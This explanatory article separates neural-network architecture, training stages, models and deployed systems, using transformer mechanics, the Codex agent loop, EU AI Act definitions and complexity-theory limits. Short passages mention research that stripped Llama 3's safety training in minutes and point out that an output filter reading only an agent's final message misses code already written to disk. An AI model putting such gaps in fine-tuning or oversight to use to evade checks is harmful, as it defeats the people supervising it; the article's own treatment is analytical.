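# Architecture, training and deployed system: how they differ and what each tells us about an AI's capability and risk

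## What architecture, learning paradigm and deployed system mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), an architecture is the design of a neural network, a learning paradigm is the kind of training the network goes through, and a deployed system is the finished product that people use. ChatGPT is a deployed system that runs one or more models. OpenAI chose each model's architecture and then trained the model in several stages. People often call all of this "the AI", which can mislead when someone claims that the AI can or cannot do something, or that it is dangerous, because the evidence often concerns one layer and the claim another. For example, a mathematical proof about networks of a certain design and a newspaper report of a chatbot's bad advice are not direct evidence for or against each other.

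### The layers

A neural network is a long calculation. Numbers go in, the network multiplies and adds them in many steps, and other numbers come out. The architecture fixes which operations happen, in what order and with what connections. It doesn't fix the multipliers, called weights, which training sets.

The transformer is a 2017 design behind most of today's language models. One step in the original version multiplies a list of 512 numbers by a table with 512 rows and 64 columns. The architecture specifies the table and its size, but not the 32,768 numbers in it. Two networks with the same architecture but different numbers in their tables may have nothing else in common. One might continue English sentences while the other fills gaps in protein sequences.

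The learning paradigm covers the data or feedback that the network gets and what the training rewards. Applying it to an architecture produces weights, and the architecture and trained weights together make a model. A model does nothing by itself. The essay *AI as systems, not just models* describes a language model as a function from text to probabilities, and "just an inert file sitting on disk" until someone supplies a prompt and a method for picking words.

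The software that supplies these things, along with tools, memory and a loop to act in, is the scaffold. Many engineers now call it a harness. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, treat the two words as near-synonyms, though they sometimes keep "harness" for the complete shipped product. They read the source code of eleven coding agents (programs that write and repair software) and found the same seven jobs in each: running the loop, communicating with the model, defining tools, managing memory, controlling permissions, coordinating sub-agents and accepting extensions. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, handles these in about 100 lines, partly by leaving sub-agents out, while the largest have about a million. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, began with six features from the research literature and had to add three after examining two real agents: how an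 agent finds its tools, how it shortens its history and what it keeps between sessions.

A deployed system is everything a user interacts with, including the models, the scaffold, filters, permissions and the servers that run them. The textbook chapter *From Models to Systems* gives the example of a company that sells transcription. Its speech-recognition model is central to the product, but customers also depend on accounts, uploads, storage, a payment service and monitoring. Laws and standards differ in where they draw the line between model and system.

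### How a transformer turns text into probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, explain how a transformer does this. Software first cuts the text into tokens. For each token, the network looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adds information about the token's position. At this stage the word "it" has the same embedding in every sentence, even though its meaning depends on the sentence. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" means the road.

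An operation called attention mixes in the context. From each token's current numbers the network computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To update "it", the network compares the query of "it" with the key of every token up to and including "it":

score = (query · key) / √(length of the key)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the network adds up the values in those proportions. If "chicken" and "road" score highly, the new numbers for "it" come mostly from the values for those words. The original transformer ran eight such comparisons in parallel, each with its own tables of weights, so that they could pick up different relations between words.

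After attention, a small network processes each token separately. Attention and this network together form a block, and a model has a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks. After the last block, a final table converts the last token's numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

Jurafsky and Martin work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax raises the constant *e* to each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

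Ordinary software, rather than the model, then picks a token. Always picking the most likely one tends to make the text generic and repetitive, so most services draw at random according to the probabilities. They usually adjust the probabilities first by dividing every score by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Two services that run identical weights can therefore produce noticeably different prose.

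### What each stage of training changes

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The network is given enormous amounts of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, the penalty is about 0.82 if the next word was "all" and about 2.5 if it was "that". The training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer at each position is the next token in the text. The network learns things such as grammar, facts and some arithmetic along the way, because they all help with prediction.

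After pretraining, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training changes this behavior, starting with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. The training objective is the same as in pretraining, and only the data differ. Developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare two responses, such as one that explains how to embezzle money and one that declines, and training makes the preferred kind more likely.

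This last stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and training adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The score need not come from people. For mathematics and programming, developers have a program check the result or run the code. The goal is no longer to predict the next token of an existing text. Afterwards, the model still writes one token at a time, but "it was trained to predict the next word" describes only part of its training.

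These stages change the weights but don't have to change the architecture. A prompt changes neither. Models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that this leaves the weights unchanged. Once the examples are removed, the model behaves as it did before.

### One request through a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer, handles a programmer's request such as "fix this bug".

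Before any model runs, the scaffold assembles a prompt. It includes definitions of the available tools: a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search and whatever else the user has connected. It also adds general instructions, which vary by model, then a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The programmer's three words come last. OpenAI's server sets the order of the opening items and can add its own message.

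The server then converts the prompt into tokens and runs the model, which is the step that uses the weights. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a shell command that prints the faulty file. This text only describes opening the file and does not open it.

The scaffold reads that text and determines what to do. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists the checks that can apply at this point: permission rules, policies, a test of whether the command is well formed, and approval by a human. In Codex, the sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside suppliers need their own protection, so the same output from the same model can be destructive through one tool but harmless through another. If the command passes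 the checks, the scaffold runs it on the programmer's machine.

The scaffold now appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Bolin explains that Codex keeps each request to the model self-contained, so every call has to include the conversation so far. The model seems to remember the file because the scaffold sends it again each time. On the next call the model may output an edit, and on the one after that a command to run the tests. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the weights stay the same throughout.

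All this makes the prompt longer, and every model has a context window, a limit on the tokens it can handle in one call. When the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary, which became the new history. Now a service on OpenAI's servers returns a condensed list, part of it encrypted. The scaffold determines when to shorten the history, and the model or the service determines what to keep. If the shortened history omits the name of the failing test, later calls run without it, and the resulting mistake will look like the model's.

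The loop stops when the model outputs a message without a tool call. Many products pass that message through a separate filter, which may be a second model, before the user gets it. In a coding agent, the message is often less important than the repaired code, which is already on the disk. A filter that reads only the final message doesn't check that code.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between model and scaffold in a similar way. In this division, the model understands language, reasons, plans and proposes actions. The scaffold supplies what the model reads, carries out the actions, stores the state of the work and checks for failures. The division is useful, though a little cleaner than the shortened history suggests.

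### What the everyday names refer to

Familiar AI terms attach to different layers, and each leaves a good deal open.

| Name | What it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Transformer" | An architecture | The data, the training and the purpose |
| "Reinforcement learning" | A learning paradigm | The network that learns, and what earns a reward |
| "Large language model" | A model, by its size and its task of predicting text | The architecture, the post-training, any tools |
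| "Reasoning model" | A model whose post-training taught it to write a chain of thought, or intermediate steps, before its answer | The architecture, and how much computation each answer gets |
| "Agent" | Usually a model in a scaffold that lets it act and react to results | Which model, which tools, which permissions |
| "ChatGPT" | A deployed system | Which models run behind it on a given day |

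The categories can also be combined in different ways. Transformers handle images and speech as well as text, and they can model proteins using amino acids in place of words. Jurafsky and Martin mention language models with other architectures, including the older LSTM, which reads text step by step and keeps a running memory, and the more recent state space models. Some language models don't write from left to right. BERT, a transformer from Google, learned by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides, and developers use it mainly to classify text. Reinforcement learning isn't limited to language models either. DeepMind used it to train AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The term "agent" is older than language models, and Guo and colleagues allow that an agent could run on hand-written rules.

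### From models to compound systems

*The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) appeared on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab in February 2024, when most public attention was on models. It argued that the best results increasingly came from compound AI systems, which it defined as systems that tackle a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a search engine or other tools. Google's AlphaCode 2, for example, generated up to a million candidate programs for one problem and then filtered them. ChatGPT Plus combined a language model with a web browser, a program that runs code and an image generator. Zaharia and Khattab's colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of applications built on language models looked up documents to put in the prompt.

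Part of their argument was economic. In their hypothetical example, a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling the training budget might raise that to 35%, whereas sampling many answers and testing each might raise it to 80%. AlphaCode had already shown that this approach works. Their other reasons still hold. A system can look up information that is missing from the model's training data, and it can withhold documents that a particular user has no right to read. Developers can also filter a model's output when they cannot train away an unwanted behavior.

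The essay predicted that compound systems would remain the leading approach. Today's coding agents support that prediction, but many techniques have also moved from the surrounding system into the model. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) describe several in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's CSET. For example, users found that models did better on hard problems when prompted to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to reason this way. Guo and colleagues report the same shift for planning, tool use and recovery from errors. The line between model and scaffold is real at any given moment, but it moves, so an ability that needed additional software in 2023 may be part of the model's weights a few years later.

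### Three faulty inferences

People can change an AI's architecture, learning paradigm and deployed system separately, so a finding about one needs further evidence before it can be applied to another. People arguing about AI skip that evidence in three ways.

The model alone doesn't show how useful or safe a product is. *From Models to Systems* reports that at the hotel site Booking.com, more accurate models of customers' travel preferences did not reliably raise sales and sometimes lowered them. Booking.com's team guessed that customers found very good predictions creepy. The chapter also borrows the example of an imaginary smart toaster, whose model will sooner or later suggest a toasting time long enough to start a fire. A fuse that cuts the power when the toaster overheats prevents the fire without improving the model.

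Others credit the model with what the complete set-up achieved. When Google launched its Gemini model, it reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Zaharia and colleagues point out that the set-ups differed. Google's software drew 32 chains of thought from Gemini for each question and returned the most common answer if enough of them agreed, while GPT-4 answered after seeing five worked examples in the prompt. With GPT-4's simpler procedure, Gemini scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

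The remaining mistake is to assume that a result for one version holds for another with the same name. Barbaste and colleagues examined eight coding agents in April 2026 and again in July. By July, Codex had copied its rival Claude Code's terms for user-defined triggers, several agents had moved rules of behaviour from their prompts into settings, and three of the study's April observations needed substantial revision. The name "Codex" is also ambiguous. Bolin lists a command-line tool, a cloud service and an editor extension under it, and at least one OpenAI model has had the word in its name. Users can also connect the command-line tool to a different server, and so to a different model, while the name on the screen stays the same.

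## How laws, standards and papers separate a model from a system

In law, whether something is called a model or a system can determine which company owes which duty. The European Union's AI Act puts some duties on the supplier of a model and others on the supplier of a system, but it does not define "AI model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) collected the definitions in use, traced their origins and proposed their own boundary between the two terms.

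### Where the definitions come from

The team searched three academic databases for work published since 2012. To find papers that discuss the terms rather than just use them, they required a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37. They also reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents by hand, focusing on the EU, the United States and China.

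Together the two searches produced 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models and related terms. The totals are rough because definitions found in both searches are counted twice and many definitions paraphrase older ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the imbalance to regulators' long-standing focus on systems.

Most official definitions are based on texts by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD adapted its 2019 account of AI from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. NIST, the US standards agency, then adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and from ISO, the international standards body. The AI Act repeats much of the OECD's wording, and the OECD considered the draft Act when it revised its own text. The definitions are similar largely because they share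 a source, so their similarity is weak evidence that they separate a model from a system in the right place.

### Two senses of "model"

In the older sense, a model represents something else. A robot that can't see into a closed fridge might use a model to predict whether the food inside is going bad, while another part of the program decides what to do about it. The OECD's 2019 definition uses this sense, describing a model as an "actionable representation" of the system's environment.

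In the newer sense, a model is the artifact that training produces, regardless of what it represents. Language models started out as models in both senses. After pretraining, GPT-3 was a model of the text that OpenAI had trained it on. Post-training made it a worse representation of that text, since it now produced offensive language less often than the text did, but people still called it a model. Sun and colleagues infer that people who build frontier AI now use the word almost entirely in the newer sense. That seems right for chatbots, although a network that forecasts the weather is still a model in both senses.

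The OECD accommodated the change in its texts without separating the two meanings. In 2019 it had one term for the representation and another, "operational logic", for the rule that turns a system's inputs into outputs. In 2022 it merged them under "AI model". By 2024 it also had to cover reinforcement learning programs that contain no representation of their surroundings, only a learned rule for choosing actions, so it extended "model" to include that rule. The OECD acknowledges in its memorandum that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist" and deliberately leaves liability aside. This approach is reasonable in a non-binding text but causes problems when a law that assigns liability uses the same wording.

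Lawmakers and companies also distinguish models from systems in different ways. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", worded much like the OECD's definition of a system. Under the AI Act's preamble, by contrast, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. OpenAI called its documentation for GPT-3 a "model card" and switched to "system card" with GPT-4. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers safety filters in the product.

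### A proposed boundary and the parts that test it

Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the weights) and their architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and returns outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these parts. To classify an unclear part, they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. Architecture doesn't consist of trained parameters, but they include it in the model because weights can't compute anything without a specification of how to apply them.

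| Part | What it is | Does it belong to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the developer puts before the user's text | No |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A small set of extra trained weights attached to an unchanged base model | Yes |
| Retrieval database | Documents that the software looks up while answering | No |
| Output filter | A check on the model's text before the user gets it | In some cases, if it has trained parameters |

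The system prompt and the adapter are the clearest cases. A system prompt isn't trained in the relevant sense, so it is outside the model however much it affects the answers. An adapter consists of trained weights and does nothing without the base model, so the two together count as one model. A firm that uses one base model with a different adapter for each of its ten customers therefore has ten models.

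Output filters are harder to classify. A list of banned words has no trained parameters, so it belongs to the system. A trained classifier passes both tests, which is why the paper's table puts filters inside the model "in some cases", but the paper calls output filters system-level components when it discusses EU law. Under another of the paper's rules, trained parts count as one model when they work together on a single inference and can't perform it separately. A trained filter can judge text by itself, so it makes more sense to call it a second model inside the same system.

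Retrieved documents are clearly outside the model, but Sun and colleagues leave open whether these documents and an agent's tools are part of the system or of its surroundings. A company's own database looks much more like a component than the public web does. Sun and colleagues also place training data "within the scope of the model", which helps with assigning responsibility but goes beyond their definition, because data are neither weights nor architecture.

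### What the AI Act attaches to each term

The AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must document how it developed the model, inform firms that build on it about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft.

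The duties for systems depend mostly on how they are used. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft Commission guidance, gives two examples from recruitment. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions, while a tool that looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements is not. The same language model could run both. The supplier of a high-risk system must meet requirements including data quality, technical documentation and quality management. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that when one company supplies the model and another builds the product, the first keeps the model duties and the second takes on the system duties.

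The missing definition matters when the second company changes what it bought. Suppose it writes a system prompt, connects a database of past hiring decisions and trains an adapter on its own records. If any of these changes creates a new general-purpose model, the company may have become a model provider with its own documentation duties. The Act doesn't specify which of the three changes alter the model and which alter only the system around it.

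The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not define "model", but they give a test for whether one is "general-purpose", based mainly on the amount of computation used in training. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, with duties that cover only the modification, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Few current modifications are likely to reach that level, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

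The recruitment company's prompt and database use no training compute, so they don't make the company a model provider, and the adapter almost certainly doesn't either. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, the adapter does change the model, but they don't try to settle how large a change should trigger new duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to downstream companies, and that further training by the original developer never creates a new model in the guidelines' sense, however much it changes the weights.

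The test is weak because computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior changes. Sun and colleagues cite work from 2024 that removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 in minutes. A company could do the same and stay far below the one-third threshold. Other researchers have suggested measuring the change in behavior directly, or sorting modifications into substantial and insubstantial ones. One proposal of the second kind counts system prompts and retrieval as insubstantial. Under the boundary above, these don't modify the model at all, so it helps to define the model before asking how much someone has changed it.

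The guidelines aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own interpretation. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, has published newer answers on the same topic. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under these answers, responsibility depends on the extent of the modification and on who controls the resulting system in operation.

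### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not fill the gap. Its changes to the definitions concern only "safety component" and company sizes.

The amendments give the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both, with some exceptions, such as sectors that have their own supervisor. Otherwise, national authorities generally supervise the system, even if the underlying model is identical. The amendments also specify what the original supplier of a system must give a company that converts it to high-risk use: technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways it can fail, and access for testing. A supplier can avoid these obligations by stating clearly that nobody may convert its system to high-risk use.

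A new ban on systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent doesn't separate the model from the rest of the system. One test of whether a supplier has broken the ban is whether the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable result. The preamble lists possible safeguards, from cleaning the training data to filtering outputs. Because the ban treats training and architecture as properties of the system, a supplier can't escape responsibility by blaming the weights.

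The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to Mayer Brown, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so the EU can enforce the duties attached to "model", the less clearly defined term, before the main duties for high-risk systems apply.

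### Three disputes

Sun and colleagues use three legal disputes to test their boundary between model and system. In one, a Shanghai court in September 2025 convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion chatbot, of producing obscene materials for profit. The app ran on another company's language model and charged for subscriptions. The developers argued that the ability to write sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court looked instead at what they had built around the model. It took their changes to the system prompt, safety settings and interaction design as evidence that they had meant to elicit such content. By January 2026 the developers had appealed.

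The distinction helped clarify the argument here because the two sides were talking about different layers. Even if the developers were right that the model could produce explicit writing, they could still have been responsible for how often their app produced it. Running the same model with a neutral prompt would be a direct way to estimate how much their choices contributed.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the underlying algorithms. OpenAI restored the service the next month after adding information for users and ways for them to exercise their rights, and by January 2025 the authority had fined it €15 million. OpenAI didn't publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the personal data used in earlier training. The restriction applied to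 the service and didn't change the model's weights, which the disputed data had already influenced. A regulator that knows a complaint concerns the model can identify who could act on it, which matters more if different companies supply the model and the service, but it would still have to work out what to do about information that nobody can selectively remove.

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, collected photographs from public websites and converted them into lists of numbers that its software can match against a new picture. By 2024 its database held more than 50 billion images. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union barred it from giving most private organizations in the US access to the database, but left it free to sell the matching algorithm on its own. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia objected to the whole process and held that the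 lists of numbers were themselves biometric data.

The American settlement therefore depended on separating the algorithm from the database, much as the proposed definitions do. A trained network computes the lists of numbers, but they fall outside the model because they are stored results, not weights. That classification doesn't determine whether the lists are biometric data, or whether Clearview should be free to sell an algorithm trained on people's photographs without their permission. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the countries reached different outcomes mainly because their privacy laws differ.

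### The limits of a survey of definitions

A survey like this is good evidence of how people use words, and it can show that "model" in a Californian law may cover what counts as a system under a European one. But its coverage is uneven, because the academic search included only English-language papers and the team often had to judge paywalled ISO standards from excerpts. The three disputes are illustrations chosen to fit the question, and no court applied the proposed definitions in any of them.

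Definitions also don't show how much each part contributes. Classifying AlienChat's prompt as part of the system doesn't show whether the prompt or the weights did more to produce the explicit messages. It also doesn't settle whether a regulator should assess risk in the model or in the finished product.

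## Arguments and proofs that infer limits from the architecture or the training objective

Some critics think that an AI's design or training already fixes what it will never manage, so nobody needs to measure how much each layer contributes to its abilities. They point to the transformer's fixed depth, the way errors accumulate in long outputs, or the training of language models to predict the next word. Each argument contains some truth, but AI models put all three to a hard test in the autumn of 2026 by proving several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics.

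### What one pass through a transformer can compute

A transformer puts every token through the same number of blocks, however long the prompt is. A longer prompt adds more tokens to process in parallel, which makes the computation wider but not deeper. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) formalizes this observation as a theorem about circuits.

A circuit here is a diagram of simple operations called gates, each of which takes zeros and ones as input and outputs a single zero or one. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The theorem uses threshold gates, which compare the number of 1s in their input to a fixed threshold. For example, one gate outputs 1 if at most three of its inputs are 1, so it outputs 0 for 110011. TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, with a number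 of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. It includes multiplication and division of long numbers.

One task that probably lies outside TC⁰ is working out where a ball ends up when it starts under one of five cups in a row and the cups are moved by a list of instructions such as "swap cups 2 and 5". With four cups, fixed-depth circuits can solve the task. With five, it is as hard as any problem in NC¹, which follows from work by the computer scientist David Barrington in the 1980s. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and its circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

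Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, in a single pass, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no choice of weights lets a transformer follow the ball through arbitrarily long lists of swaps in one pass.

The theorem assumes that, for an input of n tokens, the numbers inside the network have at most about log n binary digits and the small networks inside each block need little memory. These assumptions are reasonable, since real networks use 16 or 32 digits whatever the input's length, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) considers precisions far beyond what anyone could use in practice. Older proofs that transformers can compute anything had assumed infinitely precise numbers. The theorem concerns exact answers to every input, so a network that is right 99% of the time doesn't contradict it. It also covers only one pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that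 a model that reads its own earlier output falls outside their setting.

They also warn that the limit applies only to large enough inputs. A network could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, halving the list each time. Twenty rounds are enough for a million swaps, so if each round used four blocks, an 80-block network could do it. The theorem therefore rules out a single network that works for lists of every length, but not one that works for every list that fits in its context window. For some harder problems, nobody knows a comparable shortcut. One is checking whether a large set of if-then rules can all hold at once, which Merrill and Sabharwal also show cannot be done in a single pass, again under an unproved assumption.

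### What writing and memory add

Language models rarely answer in one pass. In the cup game, a model can write "cup 4" after the first swap, use that and the second swap to write the new position, and continue this way through the remaining swaps. Each pass does one easy step, starting from the result in the tokens already written.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that how much a transformer's computational power increases when it writes out intermediate steps depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

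| Written steps for n tokens of input | If n is 1,000 (ignoring constants) | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| log n | 10 | Little more, and no known problem where the steps help |
| n | 1,000 | The cup game, and any other task with a fixed set of states |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the class P, the problems that ordinary computers solve in a time bounded by a power of n |

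To prove the gains, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and uses attention over earlier tokens to find what the machine last wrote at a given place on the tape. The construction requires an idealized form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

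Other teams reached similar conclusions. Feng and colleagues, whose work Merrill and Sabharwal cite, showed in 2023 that written steps let transformers solve a problem in modular arithmetic that they probably can't solve without them. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues proved that a network with a fixed number of layers can solve inherently serial problems by writing out steps, where it would otherwise need more layers as the problems grew. Networks can also get extra steps by running their blocks repeatedly before they output anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these networks can match what a model computes by writing for the same number of rounds.

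Adding memory also changes what a model can compute. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a model with a limited input, which always responds to the same text in the same way, has only finitely many possible states, so it is equivalent to a finite-state machine however large it is. Schuurmans then connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory. With a fixed set of prompts and no change to the weights, the combination exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough time and storage. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) replaces the external memory with the model's own output, which can grow without limit, though some software still has to store that text and feed it back to the model.

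So the TC⁰ theorem applies only to a single forward pass. A model that writes out intermediate steps can compute well beyond TC⁰, and a system with unlimited storage can in principle compute anything computable. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, still reports that nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that a chain of thought takes them beyond it. People who cite the theorem against a chatbot that writes for ten minutes misapply it, because the chatbot runs many passes.

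A limit holds for every possible setting of the weights, but a proof that a transformer can compute something shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a network that must find the path to a goal through a simple branching map. The solution is easy to compute. But in training, the network sees the correct earlier steps of each answer and learns to continue from those, so it never learns to choose the first step, which is the only hard one.

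### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

If writing more is the way around the depth limit, an objection to long outputs matters a good deal. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, made the best-known one. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) sets it out, each token has some probability *e* of being wrong, and the probability that all n tokens are right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.001 per token, the chance of an error-free output is 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% at 10,000. A 50% chance at 10,000 tokens requires an error rate of no more than about one in 14,400.

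The argument can be made stronger. A language model can't delete a token that it has already produced, and every later token depends on the earlier ones. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls this the main structural weakness of generating text one token at a time, because an early mistake may spread through all the reasoning that follows. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) puts the idea into a rough formula in which each past error makes later ones more likely:

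error rate at step t ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here q is the error rate when everything so far is correct, and c measures how strongly earlier errors raise that rate. If c were 0.01, the error rate at step 100 would be about 2.7 times the rate at the start. The value 0.01 is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't estimate c from data. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some experimental support for the general idea. Models that had to repeat a fixed operation were nearly perfect on short sequences, but their accuracy collapsed around a certain length, faster than LeCun's formula would predict.

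Errors therefore aren't independent. This dependence can make results worse on repetitive work, but it can also improve them, because a model may detect a mistake in its earlier output. The model can't erase the bad line, but it can write that the line is wrong and continue from a corrected one. LeCun's formula counts that output as a failure. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a formal version of the compounding argument, explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is sensible if the goal is to match a reference text word for word, but much less so for a calculation or a computer program, where only the final version has to be right.

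Suppose that a model notices and repairs a share r of its errors. The chance of success becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With the same error rate of 0.001 and 10,000 tokens, repairing 90% of errors raises the chance of success from 0.005% to 37%, and repairing 99% raises it to about 90%. The chance still falls as the task gets longer, so LeCun's worry still applies. But its force depends on how well a particular model catches its mistakes, which the architecture doesn't determine.

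A checker outside the model can help even more. Suppose software tests the work every 1,000 tokens and makes the model redo any stretch that contains an error. If a stretch passes 37% of the time, it takes about 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole 10,000-token task takes about 27,000 tokens. Without the checker, the model would almost certainly fail the task. This calculation assumes that the checker misses nothing and that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. The second assumption often fails when the model lacks a fact, because it tends to repeat the same mistake. *Beyond Exponential Decay* uses this difference between independent and repeated mistakes to explain why combining several answers helps with reasoning but not with recall.

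### "It only predicts the next word"

The most popular and vaguest of the three arguments is that a language model can't really reason or plan because it only predicts the next word. This confuses what pretraining rewards with the computation the network uses to achieve it.

Pretraining scores the network's predictions but doesn't prescribe a method for making them. A network can memorize the word that follows "the capital of France is", but to reliably predict the digits that follow "4,817 × 362 =" and other problems absent from its training text, it must do something equivalent to multiplying. The objective doesn't limit how sophisticated the network's methods can be, though the architecture, the data and the amount of training may.

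Predicting one token at a time also doesn't restrict a model to short-range patterns. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so a perfect next-token predictor would also be a perfect model of whole documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this point to imperfect models. It proves that if a program can tell a model's longer passages from real ones, that program can be used to improve the model's next-token predictions. If a model can't be improved this way, no such program can tell its longer passages from real ones. However, the result concerns imitation, and a perfect imitator of human text would also reproduce human mistakes.

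Some philosophers object to the claim that language models only predict the next token. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that a system must lack some higher ability because it can be described in low-level terms. By the same reasoning, brains couldn't think because they are only cells firing. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Grzankowski, Downes and Forber accept that engineers build these models by training them to predict tokens, but argue that this description understates what the models do. Users want a joke or a piece of advice rather than just any next token, and a good model supplies it.

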